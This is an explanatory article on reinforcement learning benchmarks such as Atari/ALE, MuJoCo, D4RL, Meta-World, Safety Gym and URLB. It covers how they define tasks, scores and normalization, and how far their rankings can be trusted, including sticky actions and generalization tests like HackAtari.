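# Reinforcement learning benchmarks: what Atari, MuJoCo, D4RL, Meta-World, Safety Gym and URLB measure, and how far their rankings can be trusted

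## What a reinforcement learning benchmark consists of

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error, without being shown the right ones. After each action, the situation changes and the program receives a number called the reward. The objective is to maximize the total reward. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play video games, make simulated robots walk and handle objects with mechanical arms.

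A reinforcement learning benchmark is a shared set of problems, with rules for training on them and scoring the results, so that researchers in different laboratories can compare their algorithms. Well-known benchmarks include Atari video games, the simulated walking bodies of MuJoCo, the recorded datasets of D4RL, the robot-arm tasks of Meta-World, Safety Gym with its penalties for unsafe behavior, and URLB, in which a program practices before it is given a task.

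### A pole on a cart

A classic exercise called cart pole contains all the basic parts of a benchmark. A hinge joins an upright pole to a cart on a frictionless track, and the pole falls over if nothing moves the cart. According to the *Cart Pole* page of the Farama Foundation, which maintains the standard software for such exercises, the learning program receives four numbers at every step: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The program then pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force.

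The learning program is the *agent*. The simulated cart, pole and track make up the *environment*, which takes in the push (the *action*) and returns the four numbers (the *observation*) and a *reward*, here 1 for every step. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. One example is "push toward the side where the pole is leaning", but in current research the policy is usually a neural network, and training means adjusting the network's internal numbers.

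One run is an *episode*. It starts with the pole nearly upright and ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the center, or after 500 steps. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. A policy that drops the pole at step 40 has a return of 40, and one that keeps it up for all 500 steps has a return of 500.

### States, values and what the agent cannot see

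The usual mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, writes it with five parts:

- a set of states, X
- a set of actions, A
- a probability distribution ρ₀ over starting states
- a reward function R(x, a), which gives the reward for taking action a in state x
- a transition function P, which gives the probability of each possible next state after action a in state x

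"Markov" means that under P, the next state depends only on the present state and action. Cart pole satisfies this condition because the four numbers and the push determine what happens next, however the cart got there.

The learner looks for the policy with the highest value, which is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

V = E[ R(x₀, a₀) + γ R(x₁, a₁) + γ² R(x₂, a₂) + … ]

E stands for the average over everything random in the process. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less, which also keeps the sum finite when the task never ends. With γ = 0.99, keeping the pole up forever gives a discounted sum of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

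Benchmarks usually don't report the discounted return that algorithms are trained to maximize. Castro points out that Atari papers give the average undiscounted return, although the algorithms train with a discount. With γ = 0.99 again, a policy that balances the pole for 500 steps earns twice the undiscounted return of one that manages 250, but its discounted value is only 8 percent higher, at 99.3 compared with about 91.9. An algorithm that maximizes discounted value therefore has little to gain from an improvement that doubles its score. Castro allows that this mismatch may be useful as a kind of test condition, but wants papers to state the discount factors for both training and evaluation.

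If the two velocities are removed from the observation, an agent that sees the pole leaning 3 degrees to the right cannot tell whether it is falling or swinging back, and the correct push depends on which. The task is now partially observable, because the velocities are still part of the state but the agent no longer sees them. A partially observable Markov decision process adds to the five parts a set of possible observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. A policy that uses only the current observation may no longer be the best. One remedy is to give the policy several recent observations, since two successive angles show roughly how fast the pole is moving. Another is to keep a running estimate of which states are likely.

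Partial observability can also be deliberate. According to *Meta-World+* (2025), a revision of the robot-arm benchmark, the agent sees the goal's coordinates in multi-task learning, where one policy is trained and tested on the same several tasks. In meta-learning, where the agent has to adapt quickly to a task it has not seen, the benchmark replaces the coordinates with zeros, so the agent has to work out the goal by trial and error.

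### What a benchmark fixes beyond its environments

A benchmark needs a task as well as a simulator. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides the Markov decision process into the dynamics of a world (its states, actions and transitions) and a task defined on that world (the reward, the starting states, the discount and the point at which an episode stops). The same world can be used for many tasks. In *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), for example, a two-legged walker has to stand, walk, flip or run, with the same legs and gravity each time.

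A benchmark's designers have to choose tasks, and they should also specify which ones researchers may use for tuning. An image classifier is tested on images whose labels its makers have not seen. Reinforcement learning mostly lacks such a test set, as Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) noted in *OpenAI Gym*, and a researcher can easily fit an algorithm to the tasks on which it will be judged. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, guarded against this by tuning on five Atari games and testing on fifty others.

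The next component is the interaction budget, the number of steps or frames an algorithm may use for training. Brockman and colleagues explain that a budget is needed because extra computation can raise final performance almost at will, so without one a benchmark would compare computing power rather than algorithms. Castro lists experiments on the same Atari games with budgets from 400,000 to 200 million frames, or about two hours to 38 days of play at 60 frames per second. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) sets the budget at zero. It provides a fixed set of recorded steps, typically a million, for training and reserves the simulator for evaluation.

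A benchmark's score need not be the return. Meta-World counts successes, so its scores depend on how success is defined. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) follows the original rule, which counts an episode as a success if the object comes close enough to the goal at any moment. Some other work uses a stricter rule, which requires the object to be close enough at the end of the episode.

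Raw scores from different tasks are hard to compare, because every task has its own scale. Most benchmarks therefore measure each score against two reference values:

normalized score = (score − random score) / (reference score − random score)

A normalized score is 0 for a policy that acts at random and 1 for the reference policy or person. Many papers multiply it by 100. For the Atari game Breakout, *Atari-5* (2022) lists 1.72 points for random play and 30.5 for a human player. An agent that averages 200 points has a normalized score of (200 − 1.72) / (30.5 − 1.72) = 6.89, so it is almost seven times as far above random play as the person is. In Alien, random play scores 227.75 and the human player 7,127.7, so an agent with 2,000 points has a normalized score of only 0.26.

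The subtraction matters because a score of zero has no fixed meaning. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running body, a random policy scores −280.18 and the expert scores 12,135, according to the reference values in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

On a single task, the formula only shifts and stretches the scale, so it cannot change which algorithm is ahead. The reference values matter when you average over tasks, because the gap between them determines how much each point counts. In the basketball game Double Dunk, the human player beats random play by just 2.15 points, so one more point adds 0.47 to the normalized score, compared with 0.00014 in Alien.

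A score of 1 means matching the benchmark's expert score, which does not always come from a person. Depending on the domain, Fu and colleagues use the score of a hand-written controller or a trained agent, or an estimate of the highest possible score. Laskin and colleagues use the score of an agent trained on the task for two million steps.

The last part of a benchmark is the rule for combining the task scores into one number. When Bellemare and colleagues averaged normalized scores over their games, one of five learning methods looked far better than the rest, entirely because of the game Zaxxon. It had no such lead when they used the median. Later work often uses the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores.

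### Gym and Gymnasium

OpenAI released Gym in 2016 to give many collections of environments a single programming interface. A training program mainly uses two commands. `reset` begins an episode and returns the first observation. `step` takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward and a signal indicating whether the episode is over. The program calls `step` repeatedly until the episode ends, then calls `reset` to start another. Brockman and colleagues deliberately specified only the environment, not the agent, so that researchers could connect any kind of algorithm to it.

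"OpenAI Gym" promised that any change to an environment would bring a new version number, since results from before and after a change are not comparable. For example, the cart pole task gives a reward of 1 per step, and an episode stops after 200 steps in CartPole-v0 but 500 in CartPole-v1, so a return of 200 is perfect in the first version and poor in the second.

Gymnasium is the maintained successor to Gym. In *Gymnasium*, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) relate its commands to the theory. The `reset` command draws a state from the starting distribution, and `step` draws the next state from the transition function. Both give the agent an observation, which may leave out part of the state. Gymnasium also corrects a flaw in how Gym's interface handled the end of episodes.

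### Why falling over differs from running out of time

A cart-pole episode can end because the pole fell or because the episode reached its 500-step limit. Gymnasium calls the first *termination* and the second *truncation*. The agent can earn no more reward after a fall, but at the time limit the pole is still standing, and the agent would have kept earning reward if the episode had continued.

Many algorithms go wrong if they confuse the two, because they learn from their own predictions. After a step that brings reward r and leads to state s′, such an algorithm moves its estimate for the previous state toward a target:

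- if the episode terminated in s′: target = r
- otherwise, including at a time limit: target = r + γ × (estimated value of s′)

The second line is called bootstrapping because it uses one estimate to compute another. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and that the policy never drops the pole. Every upright state is then worth 100, and the correct target at step 500 is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. A learner that treats the time limit as a fall uses a target of 1. The same balanced pole then gets a target near 100 in the middle of an episode and 1 at the end, and because the observation doesn't include the time, the network learns an inaccurate average. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute unstable training to conflicts of this kind.

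Older versions of Gym made this mistake easy to make because the `step` command returned a single flag, `done`, for both kinds of ending and put the reason in a side field that many programmers overlooked. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022, only one of the first four Google results for "DQN tutorial" handled time limits correctly (DQN is a standard algorithm for Atari games). Version 0.26 of Gym replaced `done` with two flags, `terminated` and `truncated`. The developers rejected fixes that would have let old code keep running, because its users would never have noticed the error. The correction is small and is given in the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, where the learner drops its estimate of future reward only when `terminated` is true.

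Sometimes, though, the time limit is part of the task, as in a race over a fixed period. Pardo and colleagues argue that the agent should then see how much time is left. They tried this on Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward, and the agent learned to throw itself forward just before the end. When they instead treated the limit as a convenience for training and bootstrapped through it, an agent trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant gains from the same correction, especially on HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, whose episodes often last until the limit of 1,000 steps.

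Handling truncation correctly can still lower an agent's score. Towers and colleagues describe a racing car whose episode ends by truncation after the last lap. The agent learns to stay in control beyond the finish line, and so gives up some reward within the laps that count.

### Six benchmarks compared

MuJoCo is a physics engine, a program that computes how bodies move and collide, but researchers also use the name for the control tasks that come with Gym. Meta-World (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), Safety Gym (OpenAI, 2019), URLB and much of D4RL run on the same engine. Five of the six benchmarks therefore largely share their physics, and they differ in what the agent sees, where its experience comes from and what counts as doing well.

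| Benchmark | What the agent observes | What it controls | Where its data come from | What is scored | The question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | The game screen | A joystick with up to 18 distinct actions | Its own play | Game points, usually normalized by random and human play | Can one algorithm learn many different games from the screen? |
| MuJoCo locomotion | Positions and velocities of the body's parts | Forces at the joints | Its own trials | Return, mostly for moving forward | Can an algorithm learn to coordinate a moving body? |
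| D4RL | Mostly positions and velocities; camera images in a driving domain | Robots, a robotic hand or vehicles | A fixed dataset, with no trials during training | Return, normalized by random and expert policies | How good a policy can an algorithm extract from recorded data? |
| Meta-World | Positions of gripper and objects; the goal only in some settings | The movement and grip of a robot arm | Its own trials on up to 50 tasks | Share of episodes with a success | Can one agent learn many tasks, or use old tasks to learn new ones faster? |
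| Safety Gym | Its own body sensors and the distances to nearby objects | The motors of a simulated robot | Its own trials | Return, and safety costs against a limit | Can an agent learn a task while keeping its costs below the limit? |
| URLB | Positions and velocities, or camera images | The joints of a walker, a four-legged body or an arm | Its own trials, first without reward, then briefly with it | Return after the brief second phase, normalized by a fully trained agent | Does practice before the task is known make learning it faster? |

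## How Atari games are turned into a test

The Atari 2600 is a home video game console from 1977 with a joystick, one fire button and 128 bytes of working memory. More than 500 games came out for it, and Bellemare and colleagues built the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) so that learning programs could play them. They wanted varied tasks that no researcher had designed, since researchers who invent test problems may favor their own methods.

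ALE passes joystick actions to Stella, a program that imitates the console's hardware and runs the original game code. A short piece of code for each game reads the score and detects when the game ends. The console drew 60 frames per second, and Stella can produce up to 6,000. At that speed, 200 million frames take about nine hours to emulate, but training the neural network takes much longer.

### One decision in Breakout

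In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and each broken brick earns points. Suppose that the agent is DQN, whose network estimates the future reward for each available action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. With the usual settings, one decision goes like this:

1. The network picks an action, say LEFT.
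2. ALE sends LEFT to the emulator for four frames in a row. This is the *frame skip*, and it leaves the agent with 15 decisions per second.
3. The software ignores the first two of the four frames and merges the last two, keeping the larger value at each pixel.
4. It converts the merged picture from 210 × 160 pixels in color to 84 × 84 in gray.
5. It adds the picture to the three before it. This *frame stack* of four pictures is what the network receives.
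6. It takes the change in score over the four frames as the reward. For training, it clips the reward to −1, 0 or 1.

Old television screens faded slowly, so programmers could draw an object on every other frame without the player noticing. Step 3 merges two frames because an agent that saw only one of them might miss the object.

If you number the last 16 frames in order, the network receives four merged pairs: 3 and 4, 7 and 8, 11 and 12, and 15 and 16. This stack covers a little under a quarter of a second, which is enough to show which way the ball is moving but not always enough to predict what happens next. Bellemare and colleagues found that predicting the player's paddle exactly in Pong requires the last 18 actions. Castro therefore argues that researchers should treat ALE as a partially observable problem that stacking frames only partly solves.

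Castro also trained DQN with different frame skips and stack sizes on five games, using five seeds for each setting, and performance changed substantially. The experiment covered only DQN, so we don't know whether other algorithms are equally sensitive, but it shows that a DQN score is hard to interpret without these settings.

Frame skip is easy to set wrongly because both the environment and the training library can apply it. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), the environment repeated each action four times and a second layer of software repeated that four times again, for an effective skip of 16. The agent therefore made fewer than four decisions per second. The paper discloses this and uses the same skip in all its Atari runs, so those runs can be compared fairly with each other, but not with published scores that used a skip of 4.

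Frame skipping also affects how researchers count data. The usual budget of 200 million frames is 50 million decisions, whereas the "100k" in Atari 100k refers to 100,000 decisions, or 400,000 frames.

### Which actions the agent may choose

The joystick has nine positions, including the center, and the fire button is either pressed or not, which makes 18 actions. Many are redundant in a given game, so ALE offers a *minimal action set* for each game, with four actions in Breakout (do nothing, fire, left and right), six in Space Invaders and eight in Phoenix.

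The choice of action set changes the problem even for an agent that acts at random. In Breakout, up-left and down-left move the paddle just as left does, with or without the fire button, so six of the 18 actions in the full set move it left. Nine of the 18 press fire. A random agent using the full set moves left a third of the time and fires half the time. With the minimal set, it does each a quarter of the time. When Castro compared the two sets using DQN, the choice also had a large effect on the scores.

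The default settings have also changed. According to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026), the environments labeled v5 originally had a frame skip of 5 and the full action set. A February 2022 release changed these to a skip of 4 and the minimal set, to match most papers since DQN. The label stayed at v5, although Gym's developers had promised to give changed environments new version numbers.

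### How an episode starts and ends

A game on the console always starts in the same state. To vary the start, DQN's developers had the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, from 0 to 30, at the beginning of each episode. Most software still does this. But these *no-op starts* have no effect in Freeway, and some games don't begin until the player presses a button. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page lists Breakout among them. In Breakout, the screen stays frozen and there is no reward until the agent presses the button, both at the start and after every lost ball. Some libraries press it automatically, while others leave the agent to learn to press it. If the agent never does, the screen can stay frozen until the time limit, which is 108,000 frames by default, or half an hour of play.

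Breakout gives the player five lives. An episode can end when the agent loses its last life or, during training, whenever it loses one. This choice affects the learning targets described in the previous section. If losing a life counts as termination, the target contains no future reward, so the agent learns to treat losing any life as being as bad as the end of the game. Otherwise, the agent has to learn from its later scores that lives are valuable, because losing one often doesn't change the score at that moment.

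DQN's developers ended training episodes at each lost life but tested the agent on whole games. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues recommend against ending training episodes when a life is lost. They cite earlier evidence that it can harm performance, and they object that it gives the agent game-specific information when the aim is to test general learning.

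Castro found that whether losing a life ends the episode also has a large effect on DQN. Among popular libraries, losing a life ends the episode by default in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3, but not in Dopamine or Gymnasium. Two researchers who run DQN on Breakout with the default settings of different libraries can therefore be training on different problems.

In Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers*, a "reset" after a lost life takes one empty step and continues the same game, so the next training episode begins with the bricks already broken and one life fewer. The agent therefore gets a wider range of starting positions as well as a harsher penalty for dying.

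### What reward clipping hides

A successful action may earn one point in one Atari game and hundreds in another, so a learning rate that works in one game may fail in the next. DQN clips every reward to −1, 0 or 1 so that it can use the same hyperparameters in every game.

Clipping prevents the agent from distinguishing a small gain from a large one. In Space Invaders, enemies in higher rows are worth more points, but after clipping they all count as 1. An agent that can hit either one target worth 200 points or two worth 10 points each will prefer the two, as long as the hits come in separate decisions. The agent therefore learns to score often, but the benchmark reports the unclipped points.

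Machado and colleagues note that in some games an agent can maximize its unclipped score by repeatedly collecting the same small rewards and ignoring what a human player would see as the aim of the game.

### Winning by memory

Neither the original console nor the emulator has a source of randomness, so the same actions from the same start produce exactly the same game. An agent can therefore do well by memorizing a sequence of button presses, without looking at the screen.

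A method called the Brute exploits this. It stores the action sequences it has tried as a branching tree, with the points each branch earned. In each new game, it follows the best sequence found so far and occasionally tries a random action, which may lead to a better branch. Because nothing varies, one try is enough to know how many points a sequence earns. In an earlier comparison that Machado and colleagues cite, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

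No-op starts do not solve the problem because they create at most 31 different openings, and after each one the game is as predictable as before. Machado and colleagues found that methods like the Brute still do well with no-op starts.

Their solution is called *sticky actions*. On every frame, the emulator executes the agent's chosen action with probability 0.75 and repeats the previously executed action with probability 0.25. Suppose that a memorized sequence calls for a new action on each of ten consecutive frames. The chance that all ten happen on time is

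0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056

or about 6 percent. For a hundred changes of action, it is about 3 in 10 trillion. Once one action is late, the ball or the enemy may no longer be where the sequence needs it to be.

An agent that watches the screen loses much less. A new action is k frames late with probability 0.25ᵏ × 0.75, so the average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds. With a frame skip of 4, the chance that an action never takes effect before the next decision is 0.25⁴, or 0.4 percent.

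Machado and colleagues tested this by training the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames on five games, with and without sticky actions. The scores are averages over the last 100 training episodes:

| Game | Brute, no sticky actions | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no sticky actions | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
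| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scores about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, it falls far behind in every game, while DQN's scores hardly change.

Other ways to add randomness tend to interfere more. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and can die from a single wrong jump, so replacing some actions with random ones would kill even a good player. Delaying each action by a random time is also worse, because the agent cannot take back a delayed action. With sticky actions, the agent can switch to doing nothing before it reaches the edge, and the switch will probably take effect in time.

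Some Atari setups still don't use sticky actions. The Farama Foundation's v5 environments use them by default, but its v4 environments do not, and neither does the preprocessing described in Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers*. *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution* (2025) trains policies on the deterministic game, then tests them again with sticky actions to check for memorization.

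*AtariBench* (2026), which tests models that take in both images and text, turns sticky actions off because memorization is less of a worry when a model hasn't had millions of frames to search for a good sequence. It also scores a fixed 30 seconds of play and restarts the game if it ends early, because otherwise a small instruction about survival could change both the length of an episode and its score. These choices are sensible for its purpose, but its scores can't be compared with those of agents that play whole games.

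### The human in the human-normalized score

Atari papers usually normalize scores with the formula from the previous section. The "human" reference player is one person, a professional games tester, as Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* explains. *CALE* (Farebrother and Castro, 2024) notes that this tester's average scores have become the field's standard reference.

DQN's developers reported an average of 401.2 points in Breakout, compared with 31.8 for the tester and 1.7 for random play:

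(401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) = 13.27

DQN's human-normalized score is therefore 1,327 percent. With the slightly different reference values from *Atari-5* in the previous section, it would be 1,388 percent, about 60 percentage points higher, because the human score there is 1.3 points lower.

A weaker reference player raises an agent's score further. Bellemare and colleagues originally recorded a beginner who had never played Atari games. In Seaquest, the beginner averaged 156 points and random play 108, while one of their simple learning programs reached 665. With this beginner as the reference, the program would score about 1,160 percent. They did not use the beginner this way, and they said they were not trying to set an accurate human standard. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) instead proposes human world records as the reference. By that standard, the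 algorithms of the time were far from solving most of the games.

Machado and colleagues point out that DQN's original results came from a single training run per game, and that its developers tested the best policy found during training rather than the last one. The published error bars show how much that policy's score varied over 30 test episodes, not how much results would vary between training runs. Breakout is one of three games, along with Gopher and Pong, in which DQN scored lower once Machado and colleagues added sticky actions.

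They recommend a stricter measure, the average score over the last 100 training episodes, reported at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. An agent that learns a good policy and then loses it gets no credit for its earlier peak. In their own runs, DQN averaged 3,423 points in Asterix after 100 million frames and 2,867 after 200 million. The later results varied so much between runs that the drop may be due to chance.

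### A continuous joystick

Atari has 18 separate actions, which suits algorithms like DQN that compare a short list of options. Researchers mostly use other benchmarks to test algorithms that output continuous quantities, such as the force at a robot's joint. Farebrother and Castro built the Continuous Arcade Learning Environment (CALE) to test both kinds of algorithm on the same games.

A CALE agent outputs three numbers: how far to push the joystick (from 0 to 1), in which direction (an angle), and how hard to press fire (from 0 to 1). The software uses a threshold to convert these into one of the 18 ordinary actions. Suppose the agent pushes the stick 0.61 of the way at an angle of 2.53 radians, which is 0.50 to the left and 0.35 up. With a threshold of 0.3, this counts as up-left. With 0.4 it counts as left, and with 0.6 as no movement. Farebrother and Castro found that high thresholds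 hurt performance and settled on 0.5.

They then trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control, and it scored far below DQN overall. They point out that earlier researchers had tuned DQN for these games, but nobody had tuned SAC for CALE. SAC also had no minimal action set, and its initial settings biased it toward moving right. The gap therefore does not show that continuous control is worse at Atari. SAC still beat DQN in a few games, including Asteroids and Bowling.

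Anyone comparing CALE results should also check the software version. In May 2026, the Farama Foundation fixed an error that had caused some continuous movements, such as down-left, to trigger the wrong action.

### Smaller versions for smaller budgets

Farebrother and Castro report that one training run of 200 million frames took five to seven days on an older graphics processor. At that rate, training on 60 games with five seeds each would take one processor four to six years.

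*Atari-5* reduces the computation needed by testing on only five games: Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert. It uses regression, a statistical method, to select the games whose scores best predict an algorithm's results on the full set. There is also a ten-game version. The prediction depends on the algorithms used to fit it, so it could be less accurate for a new method with unusual strengths.

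MinAtar offers simplified imitations of five Atari games on a 10 by 10 grid, which an agent can learn with far less computation than the real games require. Its scores can't be compared with scores on the real games, but Castro argues that carefully designed experiments on such small environments can yield insights that apply to the full set.

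## What Atari scores have shown

Researchers mostly train Atari agents on either 200 million frames per game, the amount DQN's developers set, or 100,000 decisions, the amount in the 100k benchmark, which dates from 2020. The first is about 38 days of play (Castro mistakenly writes 38 hours), and the second is just under two hours.

The large budget tests how well an algorithm plays after plenty of experience, while the small one tests *sample efficiency*, or how much an algorithm learns from little experience. The 100k benchmark also uses fewer games. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) says its 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory. A good 100k score is therefore little evidence of how well an algorithm plays games in which points are rare and hard to find.

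### From DQN to a learned algorithm

DQN, published in *Nature* in 2015, learned to play 49 games from the screen, using the same algorithm and hyperparameters for every game. On 29 of them it reached more than 75 percent of the professional tester's score. It failed in games where points are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge. The player there has to climb ladders and avoid a skull to reach a key before scoring anything, and an agent that starts by pressing buttons at random almost never gets that far.

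In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first agent to outscore the human tester on all 57 games of the standard set. It trained a family of policies, some to score points and others to find unfamiliar situations, and learned during training which ones to use. But it far exceeded the 200-million-frame budget, taking tens of billions of frames on the hardest games.

The most notable recent result at 200 million frames is DiscoRL, which Oh, Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. DQN and Agent57 learn by rules that people designed, but in DiscoRL a second neural network uses the agent's recent experience to set the targets that the agent's own network moves toward. The researchers trained this second network across many agents and games to set targets that helped agents earn more reward. The version developed on the 57 Atari games reached an interquartile mean of 13.86, or almost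 14 times the tester's margin over random play, which was higher than any earlier method the researchers compared.

This score has an unusual weakness as evidence that the learning rule works in general. The agents learned each game from scratch, but they used a rule that the researchers had developed on the same 57 games. The rule also did well on benchmarks that weren't used to develop it, and those results are better evidence.

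### Learning from two hours of play

Bigger, Better, Faster (BBF) reached human level on the 100k benchmark in 2023. It learns more from each decision by training on it many more times than DQN does. The *replay ratio* is the number of network updates per decision. DQN's is 0.25, so 100,000 decisions would give it 25,000 updates. BBF works best with a ratio of 8, which gives it 800,000.

Training this hard on so little data can make a network fit its few hours of experience too closely. BBF counters this by periodically resetting part of the network and penalizing large weights. It also trains the network to predict its own internal description of future frames, so that the network learns even when it scores no points.

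Feigenbaum and colleagues built on BBF in November 2026. Their agent, MeanQ-BBF, trains five BBF networks and averages their estimates of future reward, which cancels some of the error in each. They compared three agents using five seeds per game:

| Agent | Parameters | Interquartile mean | Computation relative to BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| BBF with a wider network | 210 million | 0.72 | 14.0 |
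| MeanQ-BBF | 195 million | 0.96 | 8.1 |

The wider network shows that the gain doesn't come from size alone, but the gain is modest. MeanQ-BBF beat BBF on 15 of the 26 games while using eight times the computation.

The 0.96 is also not a record. All three agents used a replay ratio of 2 to save computation, and BBF's developers reported a higher score at a ratio of 8. The comparison leaves out agents such as EfficientZero V2 and DreamerV3, which learn a model of the game and use it to plan or practice.

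### Superhuman compared with whom?

A normalized score above 1 means that an agent beat one professional games tester, so whether to call the agent "superhuman" depends on how good the tester was.

In Ms. Pac-Man, an agent's standing against humans depends heavily on which human score is used. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues measured a DQN agent at 4,232 points and people recruited online at an average of 997 after 10 to 15 minutes of practice. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives reference scores of 6,951.6 for the tester and 307.3 for random play. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff and colleagues, 2019) lists a world record of 290,090.

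| Reference player | Points | DQN's normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited online | 997 | 569% |
| Professional tester | 6,952 | 59% |
| World record holder | 290,090 | 1.4% |

The same DQN agent can accurately be described as far above human level, well below it, or barely better than random play, depending on how "human" is defined.

Toromanoff and colleagues preferred world records as the reference, and they also objected to the usual limit of half an hour per game because some records take much longer to set. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) similarly counts only a score above the best human's as superhuman. When the reference is an average player, it counts a score of 1 as human-level. Agent57 beat a competent player at every game, which is impressive but does not show that it was superhuman at every game by that standard.

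### The same game, slightly changed

Researchers normally train and test an agent on the same game, so its score cannot show whether it learned a general skill, such as intercepting a ball, or a trick that works only in that exact version. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced software for testing this. It changes the contents of the console's memory while the game runs, which can recolor objects, stop enemies or rearrange a maze.

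Pong is the clearest case, because an agent can learn to watch the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height closely tracks the ball's. In the "lazy enemy" version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. This should not make the game harder, since the ball behaves as before.

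Agents trained on the original game with PPO, a standard algorithm that improves its policy in small steps, fell from 16.0 points to −12.6 on the lazy-enemy version (the worst possible score is −21). When Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on the lazy-enemy version from the start, it reached 18.1. The changed game is easy to learn, so the drop shows that what the agents had learned on the original did not carry over.

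This would have been hard to discover by inspecting the agent. Maps of which parts of the screen influence its decisions highlight the ball and both paddles, as they would if the agent were playing properly.

The agents in that first test had trained on only 10 million frames, so they might simply have been undertrained. Blüml and colleagues repeated the test a year later with agents, most of them trained on 200 million frames, and also tested 128 people on 15 of the games. Each person practiced the original game, played it for 15 minutes, then played a changed version for another 15. The agents could not learn during the test. The table gives typical scores for PPO, for the people and for IMPALA, an algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of the game at once.

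| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, changed | People, original | People, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy enemy | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 | 8.4 | 10.3 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 | 7.6 | 33 | 35 | 17.7 | 35.8 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 | 1,158 | 11,514 | 8,252 | 238 | 287 |
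| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 301 | 9 | 281 | 0 | 1,373 | 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 | 460 | 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 | 357 | 3,652 | 631 | 997 | 674 |

Because a change can also make random play more or less rewarding, Blüml and colleagues compare margins over random play:

change = (margin in the changed game − margin in the original) / margin in the original

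Random play scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong. PPO's margin over that score falls by 85 percent, from 38.6 to 5.6. IMPALA's margin falls by 10 percent, and the human players' margin rises by about 55 percent.

Human players improved on 13 of the 15 games. All the algorithms lost much of their margin on most of the games, and IMPALA lost more than half of its margin on ten. Some of the changes were tiny. The three-pixel shift in Space Invaders, which a person might not notice, cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475.

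### How much the changed games prove

The comparison between agents and people calls for caution. The people all played the original version first, so practice may explain some of their improvement. Most of them were also poor players whose scores had little room to fall, whereas PPO's score in Pong started close to the maximum of 21. IMPALA still scored higher than the people on the changed versions of Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders.

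An agent can also score zero on a modified game because that version is hard to learn, rather than because the agent failed to adapt. In the original Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching her joey. An agent that specializes in punching has no way to score when the monkeys are gone. In the 2024 experiment, even a PPO agent trained on the version without enemies scored zero, so that version is hard for PPO to learn. People do well because they can see that they should climb to the joey. The result shows that the agent never learned to rescue the joey, but unlike the Pong result, it doesn't show that the agent relied on a misleading cue.

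These objections don't explain why PPO lost 99 percent of its score in Breakout with a red paddle. The rules, the ball's path and the points were all the same.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive information about the objects on the screen, such as their positions, instead of the raw picture. Color changes barely affected these agents, but most changes to gameplay still affected them. Among the agents they tested, those that combined a list of objects with a decision tree lost the least performance, about 20 percent overall. IMPALA's average score stayed above the human tester's even on the changed games. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the way it gathers data and updates its policy may explain this, but they did not test it.

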